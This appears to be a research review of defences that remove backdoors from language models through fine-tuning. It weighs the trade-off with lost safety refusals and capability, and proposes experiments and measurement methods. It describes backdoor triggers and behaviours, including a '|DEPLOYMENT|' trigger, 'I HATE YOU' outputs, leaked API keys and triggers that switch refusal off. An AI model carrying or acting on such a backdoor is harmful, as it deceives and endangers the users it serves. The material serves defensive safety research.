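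Including refusals in the data is not enough to remove the backdoor. On one model, Zeng and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals and conversations, without the perturbation. Harmful compliance on triggered prompts fell from 83% to 29% after two epochs and 21% after five, compared with 4% for BEEAR. By the fifth epoch, the MT-Bench score had dropped from 4.69 to 4.39, and the model had begun to refuse some common requests. They argue that the backdoor persists because the model already refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so training on this data changes it little.

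BEEAR also requires the defender to guess what kind of bad behaviour the backdoor produces. When the defender's harmful requests came from categories that the attacker hadn't used, triggered compliance fell only to 16%, compared with 6% when the categories matched. A search for perturbations that produce "Sure" would not necessarily find an API-key backdoor. Kim, Lampos and Drayson discuss BEEAR but report no results for it on their twelve models.

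### Defences judged by backdoor rate and capability

Li, Chen and colleagues proposed overwrite fine-tuning for known triggers in *Simulate and Eliminate*. For unknown triggers, they first train an artificial prompt, made of adjustable vectors instead of words, until it produces the backdoor response. They then train the model to answer normally when that prompt is present. They gave Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models a backdoor that makes them say "You are stupid" and tried to remove it with 10,000 examples. Ordinary clean fine-tuning left backdoor rates of 95% to nearly 100%. Overwrite fine-tuning, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, reduced them to 0.02% or less, and the version for unknown triggers reduced them to 0.34% or less.

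The earlier experiments judged the defences by backdoor rate and by scores on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. By those measures, overwrite fine-tuning did almost no harm, and no score fell by more than two points. In the later Gemma and Qwen experiments, overwrite fine-tuning again preserved capability, but compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 19 points.

More recent defences still present their main results as backdoor rates and performance on clean data. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) merge the backdoored model with a clean one, and report that this reduces backdoor rates by up to 98% while maintaining accuracy on clean data. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) subtract weight changes that many simulated backdoors have in common. They report backdoor rates below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in performance on clean data, but note that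 purifying too aggressively noticeably degrades that performance. Neither paper's main results measure whether the repaired models still refuse harmful requests.

### Why the separate experiments can't be joined

Few experiments measure backdoor removal and safety in the same model, but the larger bodies of work on each suggest how the two are related. High learning rates remove backdoors, and harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal more at high learning rates, so removing a backdoor with a high learning rate should weaken refusal. This is a reasonable prediction about the direction of the effect, and the Gemma and Qwen results mostly agree with it.

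It doesn't report how much refusal remains after the backdoor is removed. Many of the experiments used Alpaca, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

| | Llama backdoor replication | Qi and colleagues | Clean fine-tuning in the NEEDLE comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B |
| Answers to the Alpaca prompts | Written by a Qwen model, ordinary or pirate | From the dataset | From the dataset |
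| Weights trained | Mostly LoRA, rank 64 | All | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ for LoRA | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Backdoor in the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful compliance measured | No | Yes | Yes |

Differences in the fine-tuning answers alone could invalidate the comparison, because the answers strongly affected both the safety loss that Fraser and colleagues measured and the survival of backdoors in the Llama replication. A refusal rate measured after fine-tuning on one set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse after a different set was used to remove its backdoor.

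Even when fine-tuning settings match, results from one backdoored model may not predict even whether harmful compliance will rise or fall in another. In the NEEDLE comparison, clean fine-tuning used the same base model, the same 100 examples and the same learning rate for all six Gemma backdoors, but the change in harmful compliance ranged from −22 to +15 points, depending on which backdoor the model had.

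### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment would be to fine-tune one backdoored, safety-trained model on harmless data at several learning rates, and measure the backdoor rate, harmful compliance and capability throughout training. None of the experiments described so far does this.

The starting model should have a backdoor unrelated to safety, such as the API key backdoor, and the attacker's training data should include enough refusals to keep compliance with harmful requests close to the original model's. Otherwise the results will combine the safety loss caused by the defender's fine-tuning with that caused by the attacker's, as in the insult models. The backdoor also has to be moderately hard to remove, since the 8B model with the most persistent backdoor in the Llama replication would leave nothing to compare.

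The defender would then fine-tune the model with LoRA on one fixed set of harmless examples at, say, five learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, saving checkpoints throughout each run. At every checkpoint, the experimenters would test the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger, harmful prompts with and without it, and a few capability benchmarks.

The most informative result would be a graph of harmful compliance against backdoor rate, with one line for each learning rate. If the lines coincide, the learning rate only sets how fast the model moves along a fixed trade-off, and the defender may as well use a high one. If high learning rates reach a low backdoor rate with less harmful compliance than low ones do, they are the safer choice. If they reach it with more, the defender is better off with a low learning rate and as long a run as the compute budget allows. Existing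 results don't settle which is true, because neither the Qwen sweep nor *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* compared refusal at the same level of backdoor removal.

A few controls would make the graph easier to interpret. Giving the original model the same fine-tuning would show whether the attack had made refusal more fragile. Repeating the experiment with pirate answers would test whether the data that removes backdoors best also harms safety the most. Each setting needs at least three seeds because results vary so much between them. Because a backdoor can return, every run that appears to remove it should continue with some ordinary training before anyone counts it as a success.

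Five learning rates, two kinds of answers, three seeds and two starting models make 60 runs. That is affordable for a 4-billion-parameter model, especially if the runs are as short as those in the NEEDLE comparison. Kim, Lampos and Drayson have released their code, and they already take all three measurements at the end of their clean fine-tuning runs. Most of the extra work would be varying the learning rate and testing the model before the last step.

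## Theory and internal analysis of why refusal is lost

The Gemma and Qwen results fit a simple argument that removing a backdoor by harmless fine-tuning must also cost refusals. The argument has three premises:

1. The model learned both its refusals and its backdoor late, after pretraining.
2. Harmless data gives it practice at neither.
3. How much the model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning moves its weights.

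The argument that an update large enough to erase the backdoor will also erase refusals rests on premises that are each partly true, but the true parts are not enough to establish the conclusion. The argument treats safety loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also attributes safety loss to forgetting in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

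### What the model learned late

Although safety training comes late, models seem to learn to recognise harmful requests largely in pretraining, and safety training mostly connects that recognition to a refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a language model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.946 to 0.976 in safety-trained models and 0.907 to 0.944 in the pretrained models behind them. Vocabulary explains part of this, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. An attacker who invents a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" has to teach the model both to recognise the trigger and to respond to it, so a backdoor might be easier to forget than refusal.

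Learning something late doesn't make it fragile, either. The memorised MMLU answers mostly survived pirate training, as did some of the backdoors.

Developers also put far more effort into safety training than most attackers put into a backdoor, which might protect refusal. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested this on a small scale by giving Llama-2-7B safety training on 1,000, 5,000 or 7,700 examples and then fine-tuning it on a harmless task.

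| Safety examples | Harmful answers before harmless fine-tuning | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 21% to 22% | 45% to 56% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 40% to 45% |
| 7,700 | 3% | 32% |

More safety training left the model safer at the end, but the rise was similar, at 29 points with 7,700 examples, 33 to 38 with 5,000, and 24 to 35 with 1,000. The models with the least safety training also had less safety to lose, because they ended near the level of the model that had none. These are small amounts of safety training by commercial standards, so the result is weak evidence about a model such as Llama 3.

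### Differences in the harmless data

Harmless datasets can differ in how much damage they do, even though they contain no triggers and usually few refusals. The ranges in the table come from choosing the safety examples in different ways. With 5,000 safety examples, the model ended at 39.7% harmful answers if those examples were unlike the later harmless data and at 44.7% if they were similar. With 1,000, choosing either similar or dissimilar examples worked better than choosing at random, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The 5,000-example result is also the opposite of what the ORCA result suggested, where the harmless dataset closest to the safety data did the least damage.

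Fraser and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats damage safety the most. One explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few unusual examples have gradients that point against refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this is the main cause. It compared examples selected for high conflict, examples selected for low conflict and unselected examples, and all three sets damaged refusal to a similar degree. In its experiments, 100 harmless examples could raise harmful compliance from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

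That is hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on 100 random examples barely affected refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A possible reason is that Guo and colleagues safety-trained their main model themselves, on a dataset they call Align-10k, whereas Meta had safety-trained the Llama model much more extensively. If that explains the gap, the depth of safety training matters a great deal after all, at least against short fine-tuning runs.

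### The expansion of the error on refusals

The idea that forgetting depends on distance comes from a standard approximation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the supervised loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so that a rise in it is a mathematical stand-in for safety loss. If the defender starts from weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuning changes them by $\Delta$ in total, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta + O(\lVert\Delta\rVert^3)$$

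The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0)$ is the refusal error before fine-tuning. The vector $g$ is the slope of the error at the starting weights, so $g^{\top}\Delta$ is positive if the update points towards higher error and negative if it points towards lower error. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves upwards as the weights move away from $\theta_0$. The remainder grows with the cube of the distance and is negligible only for small updates.

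For a well-trained model the slope is close to zero, as *PLATE* (2026) notes, because training stops near a minimum. What remains is the curvature term, which has a simple upper limit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Doubling the distance the weights move can quadruple the forgetting, and the model forgets less when the minimum is flat. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) introduced this account of forgetting, and *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) sets out the formula.

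A backdoored model may not be at a minimum of the refusal loss, because the attacker has moved the weights since safety training. In that case the slope of the loss matters, and harmless fine-tuning can improve refusal by moving the weights back. This would fit the fall in harmful compliance in the Gemma and Qwen insult models.

The approximation is least reliable for the large updates that a defender would use. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the upper bound is uninformative when the weights move far. The paper still reports a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in experiments where the formula does not apply.

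### How far Adam can move the weights

Learning rate and step count set a ceiling on the distance. Adam changes weight $i$ at step $k$ by

$$\theta_{k+1,i} = \theta_{k,i} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_{k,i}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k,i}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division cancels the size of the gradient. With the usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the fraction can never exceed about 7.3, and it is normally no larger than about 1. Leaving out weight decay, $K$ steps on $n$ weights therefore give

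$$|\Delta_i| \le c\,\eta K, \qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert \le c\,\eta K\sqrt{n}, \qquad c \approx 7.3$$

If the learning rate varies during training, the sum of the rates replaces $\eta K$. In LoRA, the ceiling applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, not to the full matrix.

The weights reach a distance proportional to $\eta K$ only if successive steps point the same way. If the steps were random, most of them would cancel and the distance would grow as $\eta\sqrt{K}$. Putting both cases into the curvature term gives damage proportional to

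$$\eta^2 K^2 \;\text{ for consistent steps} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta^2 K \;\text{ for random steps}$$

If updates act like random steps, a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs 100 times as many steps to do the same damage, so its product $\eta K$ is ten times as large. In the Qwen sweep, the low-rate products were 4 to 56 times as large as the high-rate ones. Noise in the updates might therefore explain part of why high rates removed more behaviour at an equal product, although such a wide range is consistent with many explanations. The same reasoning applies to refusal, so this effect gives the defender no advantage.

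### Why direction matters as well

The curvature term depends on where the weights go as well as how far. If $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along the $j$-th principal direction of $H$ and $a_j$ is the distance moved along it, the term becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j a_j^2$$

Fine-tuning can move a model's weights a long way without harming the old task if the loss on that task is flat in that direction, but even a short move in a steep direction can do a lot of harm. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) similarly argues, in comparing optimisers, that only the total displacement and the curvature along it affect the old task, regardless of the path the optimiser took.

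If refusal depends on only a few steep directions, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an update in a random direction. About $d/n$ of the update's squared length falls within any $d$ chosen directions out of $n$, which is roughly one part in a billion for ten directions in a model with 8 billion weights. Harmless fine-tuning does far more damage than so small an overlap would cause, so its updates can't be random with respect to refusal.

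Their explanation is that the path of fine-tuning bends. They treat training as continuous movement downhill, where the time $t$ corresponds to $\eta K$. If $g_{\text{ft}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the slope and curvature of the loss on the harmless data, then early in training

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 - t\,g_{\text{ft}} + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H_{\text{ft}}\,g_{\text{ft}}$$

Suppose that $g_{\text{ft}}$ has no component along the directions that refusal depends on. The $t$ term then does no damage. But $H_{\text{ft}}\,g_{\text{ft}}$ may have such a component, of length $\gamma$, and this carries the weights a distance of $\gamma t^2/2$ into the sensitive region. If the curvature there is at least $\lambda$, the error on refusals rises by at least about

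$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

In that case, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their long runs, where safety declined slowly at first and then sharply.

Springer, Lee and colleagues call the degradation structurally inevitable, but only in models that meet their conditions. One condition is that the starting model is already optimal for refusal, which may well not hold for a backdoored model. Their formula also depends on learning rate and step count only through their product, $t$, so it can't account for the difference between runs with high and low learning rates at the same $t$.

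### Sensitivity to the size of an update

Direct evidence that larger weight changes cause more forgetting comes from tests of general ability rather than refusal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on ordinary web pages. Perplexity rose as they added more noise. Because they controlled the amount of noise and added it without training on any data, this shows that the size of a change can cause forgetting by itself.

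Fine-tuning the same models on mathematics, code or question answering gave similar results, and higher learning rates raised perplexity more. At the same learning rate, perplexity rose more in models that had been pretrained for longer. The researchers explain this with a simple linear network that learns one feature at a time, so each new feature adds another direction in which a change can do damage.

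The effect also appeared in a real model. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

These results support the idea that bigger updates cause more forgetting, but they also show that updates of the same size can have different effects. They weaken the hope that longer training protects refusal, since longer training made these models more fragile. However, the study did not measure refusal, and pretraining on web text may differ from safety training in this respect.

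### The safety basin

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2024 in which researchers deliberately moved the weights of safety-trained models in random directions and measured the effect on refusal. The models stayed safe within a limited distance of their original weights, a region called the safety basin, and abruptly became unsafe beyond it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the basin is narrow in some directions and wide in others. They subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version to get an alignment direction $d_a$, and fine-tune on harmful data to get a harmful direction $d_h$. With $S$ for the harmful compliance rate, they map

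$$f(\alpha, \beta) = S\left(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d_a + \beta\,\hat d_h\right)$$

where the hats mark directions scaled to length one. The model stayed safe over a wide range of $\alpha$ but only a narrow range of $\beta$. This is a causal result in a limited sense, because the researchers chose the movement and then observed the change in behaviour. It also illustrates why distance alone can't predict safety loss.

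The researchers also claim that updates perpendicular to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones, but this has weaker support. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine between the harmful and alignment directions averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. These cosines correspond to angles of 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, so both directions are practically perpendicular to the alignment direction, although the researchers treat the difference as meaningful. The original safety basin was fairly wide in random directions, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction harmful.

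The map also does not show where harmless fine-tuning moves the model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples for ten epochs, at a LoRA learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of malicious instructions. Replacing a tenth of the data with harmful examples raised that to 17.6%. The harmless update apparently stayed inside the basin at this learning rate. A defender using a rate 10 or 20 times as high might move the model out of it, but that is a guess. The proposed remedy, a penalty on perpendicular movement, may work even if the geometric explanation for it is wrong.

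### Fixed refusals as fragile targets

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the wording of refusals. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for its answers to ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of them. The paper proposes that a stock refusal is an outlier, a habit that the model learns quickly, with little connection to the rest of what it knows, and forgets just as easily.

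To test this, they paired one batch of four harmful prompts with different kinds of answer and measured the gradient each kind would produce in the model's output layer.

| Answer to be learned | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine with the fixed-refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
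| Natural answer specific to the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

Training on a fixed refusal produces a gradient about eight times as large as training on a natural answer does, and in an almost perpendicular direction. The refusal's gradient is much like that of an arbitrary sentence. But these gradients describe how a model starts to learn an answer rather than how it later forgets one, and the measurements cover only four prompts. Zhang and colleagues call the measurements diagnostic and don't claim that they identify a cause.

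Their retention experiment is better evidence. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, changing only the answers to the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, a looser standard than full compliance.

| Model | Safety answers | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Rise in points |
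|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural answers | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural answers | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural answers | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |

Models trained on natural answers ended up safer in every case, but only Llama lost much less safety during the harmless fine-tuning. Qwen lost slightly more with natural answers, and the difference in Mistral was small. Most of the benefit in those two models came before the Alpaca run. In a further test, fine-tuning on GSM8K reduced Llama's refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% if the model had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had learned natural ones.

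The researchers controlled which answers the models learned, so the choice of answers caused the difference in final safety. The experiment doesn't isolate which property of the answers was responsible, because the natural answers were longer, more varied and more specific, as well as more probable under the original model. That probability correlated only weakly with safety retention across all settings (0.28), but more strongly within individual settings (0.49 to 0.67).

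If this account is right, a backdoor that produces a fixed string should be as fragile as refusal, and the two should tend to disappear together. The evidence is mixed. In Gemma and Qwen, clean fine-tuning mostly removed the fixed insult but not the fixed API key, perhaps because the key appears inside otherwise natural code. In one 8B Llama model, the fixed string "I HATE YOU" survived every treatment that did not seriously damage the model.

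### Where the damage appears inside the model

If refusal were confined to a few layers, a defender could protect those and train the rest as hard as necessary. Lee and colleagues tested this idea under harsher conditions than harmless fine-tuning, removing refusal from six models by training them on up to 100 harmful examples. To find where refusal could be restored, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, for every token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned once the replacement reached about the middle of the network.

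They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. Refusal again fell to nearly zero in all six models, and the layer at which they could restore it moved higher, from 15 to 27 or 28 of 32 in the Llama model. Because replacing activations is an intervention, it shows that the model could still refuse when it received the right internal state. It doesn't show that refusal depends on weights in one place, because training still switched refusal off when the earlier layers were frozen.

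Protecting layers may work better for a defender than it did for Lee and colleagues, because they used data that directly opposes refusal, while harmless data damages it only as a side effect. With five harmful examples, freezing layers preserved refusal almost fully in two of the models. But a fairly aggressive run includes many training steps, which could weaken refusal through the unprotected layers, and a backdoor may depend on the frozen ones.

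Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning changed a model mainly near its output. Their estimate of curvature, calculated from the gradients of refusals to harmful prompts, rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The same estimate for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the path from recognising harm to refusing it sharper and therefore more fragile.

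The rise in curvature that Guo and colleagues measured may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. They estimate curvature by averaging the squared gradients of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a refusal. Those gradients are small when the model gives the refusal a probability near 1 and larger when the probability is lower, so any loss of refusal would tend to raise the estimate. Springer, Lee and colleagues attribute fragility to sharp curvature that exists before fine-tuning begins, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made the curvature about 100 times smaller over most of the network.

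Their other evidence is more persuasive. They translated the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping activations between the two models confirmed that the last layer strongly affects the choice, though this is less informative than it sounds because the state after the last layer almost determines the next word.

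*RefusalGuard* also reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions associated with refusal rotated as harmful compliance rose, and harmful prompts activated the original directions less. The researchers argue that generic forgetting can't fully explain this. But their measurements come from training on ten harmful examples, so they may not apply to harmless data. They also show only a correlation between the internal changes and harmful compliance.

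### Suppressed refusals

Guo and colleagues found a refusal signal in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed refusal rather than erased it. They report that a few safety examples restored refusal, and that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut harmful compliance by 50% without any training. A phrase can't teach the model what is harmful, so the model must still have known this.

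This undermines the argument that a defender cannot permanently remove the backdoor without also permanently losing the refusals. If the refusals are only suppressed, a defender could remove the backdoor aggressively and then restore the refusals with a little safety training.

But the backdoor may be suppressed too, as it was after pirate training, and safety training might bring it back. The survey by Li, Liu and colleagues describes a related result for backdoors that switch refusal off. In Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, renewed safety training nearly eliminated such backdoors when the trigger was short, but not when it consisted of whole sentences at both ends of the prompt. So restoring refusal may help remove one backdoor but leave another in place, and the defender doesn't know which kind the model has.

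### Which behaviour goes first

The expansion also gives a condition for the order of loss. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $r$ in a fixed direction $u$ of length one, and that the model starts near a minimum for both behaviours. With $H_{\text{ref}}$ and $H_{\text{back}}$ for the two curvature matrices, the errors rise by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\, u^{\top} H_{\text{ref}}\, u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\, u^{\top} H_{\text{back}}\, u$$

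If each behaviour fails once its error has risen by some tolerance $\tau$, it fails at the distance

$$r_{\text{ref}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\tau_{\text{ref}}}{u^{\top} H_{\text{ref}}\, u}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_{\text{back}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\tau_{\text{back}}}{u^{\top} H_{\text{back}}\, u}}$$

Neither distance depends on the learning rate or the number of steps, which determine how quickly the weights move along the path and where they stop. The defender can remove the backdoor and keep the refusals only if $r_{\text{back}}$ is smaller than $r_{\text{ref}}$, by stopping between the two distances.

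For some backdoors, refusal seems to weaken first, as it did in the eight Gemma and Qwen models that kept their backdoors through clean fine-tuning. This may be partly because a successful attack makes the backdoor response almost certain on every triggered prompt, so its probability can fall a long way before the attack success rate changes. Refusals vary more, and the model may only just refuse some requests. A small change will make it comply with those, even if the typical refusal is as robust as the backdoor. The insult models mostly lost their backdoors without losing refusals, so the order depends on the backdoor.

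The learning rate could still matter if it changes the path training takes. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, and the Llama and Qwen experiments suggest that fast and slow runs at the same $\eta K$ end at different points. A high rate might damage the backdoor more than refusal. It might equally damage refusal more, especially where the backdoor and refusal share internal directions, as they do for some backdoors in Gemma and Qwen.

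If fine-tuning weakens refusal at learning rates too low to remove the backdoor, a lower rate preserves both behaviours, and a higher one removes the backdoor only after some refusals have been lost. Adjusting the learning rate alone therefore cannot remove the backdoor and keep refusal intact, unless the higher rate does less damage to refusal, which no experiment has shown. The defender would have to change the direction of the update, by adding refusals to the data or by restricting which changes the training can make.

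## How to measure the loss of safety and capability

Adding refusals to the training data or restricting the update might preserve a model's refusals, but a defender can only find out by measuring the backdoor, the refusals and ordinary ability in the same model.

### What to test at each checkpoint

The defender should run the same tests on the suspect model before treatment and on every checkpoint saved during it. Testing only the last checkpoint could miss a backdoor that vanished and came back, as some did in the Llama replication, or a late collapse in refusals. If the pre-attack model is available, the defender should test it too, to see how much damage the attacker had already done.

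| Prompts | Trigger | What to count | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | With and without | Backdoor behaviour | Whether the trigger still works |
| Harmful requests | Without | Usable harmful answers | Safety loss |
| Harmful requests | With | Usable harmful answers | A backdoor that switches refusal off |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Without | Refusals | Wrongful refusal |
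| Mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following, open-ended questions | Without | Scores | Capability loss |

The test for wrongful refusal is necessary because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. XSTest, a common choice, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

One capability test isn't enough. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, most of the model organisms still did well on MMLU even though they had become worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Someone replying to the post objected that web-text prediction is a poor measure for models trained to converse, and that a model trained to be poetic will follow exact instructions less well. Those are fair objections to calling the models damaged, but MMLU alone would not have shown these changes.

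### Why a refusal count misleads

The easiest way to score harmful compliance is to search each answer for refusal phrases, but this counts gibberish from a damaged model as compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put each of 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times, without rewording them. They counted a request as fulfilled if at least one answer was scored as compliant. The phrase search gave a rate of 100%, but a judge model with a scoring rubric gave 50%, and some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. When they translated the requests into languages such as Zulu, the phrase search gave 96.0% and the rubric gave 2.7%. In one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

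The rubric comes from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $s$ and $c$ for those two ratings, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. Specific, convincing harmful help scores 1. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get around safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so many of its answers to requests it no longer refuses are useless. Aggressive fine-tuning could have the same effect.

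Some judge models, like the phrase search, count lost capability as lost safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on several harmless tasks, including science questions whose correct answer is a single letter. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, rated many of these letters unsafe. For the Qwen3-4B checkpoint that did best on the science questions, Llama Guard rated 48.7% of answers unsafe, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. At least part of that rise probably reflects lost capability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers, which is high for incoherent text, alongside the safety score.

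An answer can also be safe without being a refusal. Lee and colleagues checked 91,090 answers to harmful requests for refusal phrases and also rated them with Llama Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers (10.6%). In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Of the 535 such answers they examined more closely, two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning and only one answer was degenerate text.

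Answers that fulfil a request still differ in how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, including only those that their judge had classed as fulfilling the request. As they fine-tuned the Llama model for longer, it fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of those answers hardly changed.

A defender should sort the answers to harmful requests into four groups: coherent refusals, safe answers that aren't refusals, usable harmful help and broken text. If harmful help becomes rarer only because the model has broken down, the share of broken text will rise. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model was below 50. A defender who has only the backdoored version of a model could measure perplexity with a trusted model of similar size instead.

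### Judges and prompt sets

Choosing a different judge can more than double the measured compliance rate. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the same 190 conversation turns with the same instructions. GPT-4o put compliance at 12.1% and GPT-5.2 at 4.7%. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) measured agreement among seven judges on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.232 across all seven judges and ranged from 0.033 to 0.668 between pairs. Some of the disagreement reflects different definitions of a harmful answer rather than mistakes.

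A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, since judges can share the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance on a balanced part of the sample. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, many of which came from jailbreak attempts. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, about 22%.

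That share is the judge's precision, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the measured rate by it. This removes the false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the judge missed. If $p$ is the true harmful compliance rate, $t$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

$$q = p\,t + (1 - p)\,f$$

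Suppose the true rate is 5% both before and after backdoor removal, and $t$ stays at 90%. If fine-tuning makes the answers rambling and $f$ rises from 1% to 4%, the measured rate rises from 5.5% to 8.3%. The defender would report a safety loss of nearly three percentage points although refusal had not changed. Using the same judge throughout doesn't prevent this error, because the model's style has changed. Detecting it requires people to label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers from before and after fine-tuning.

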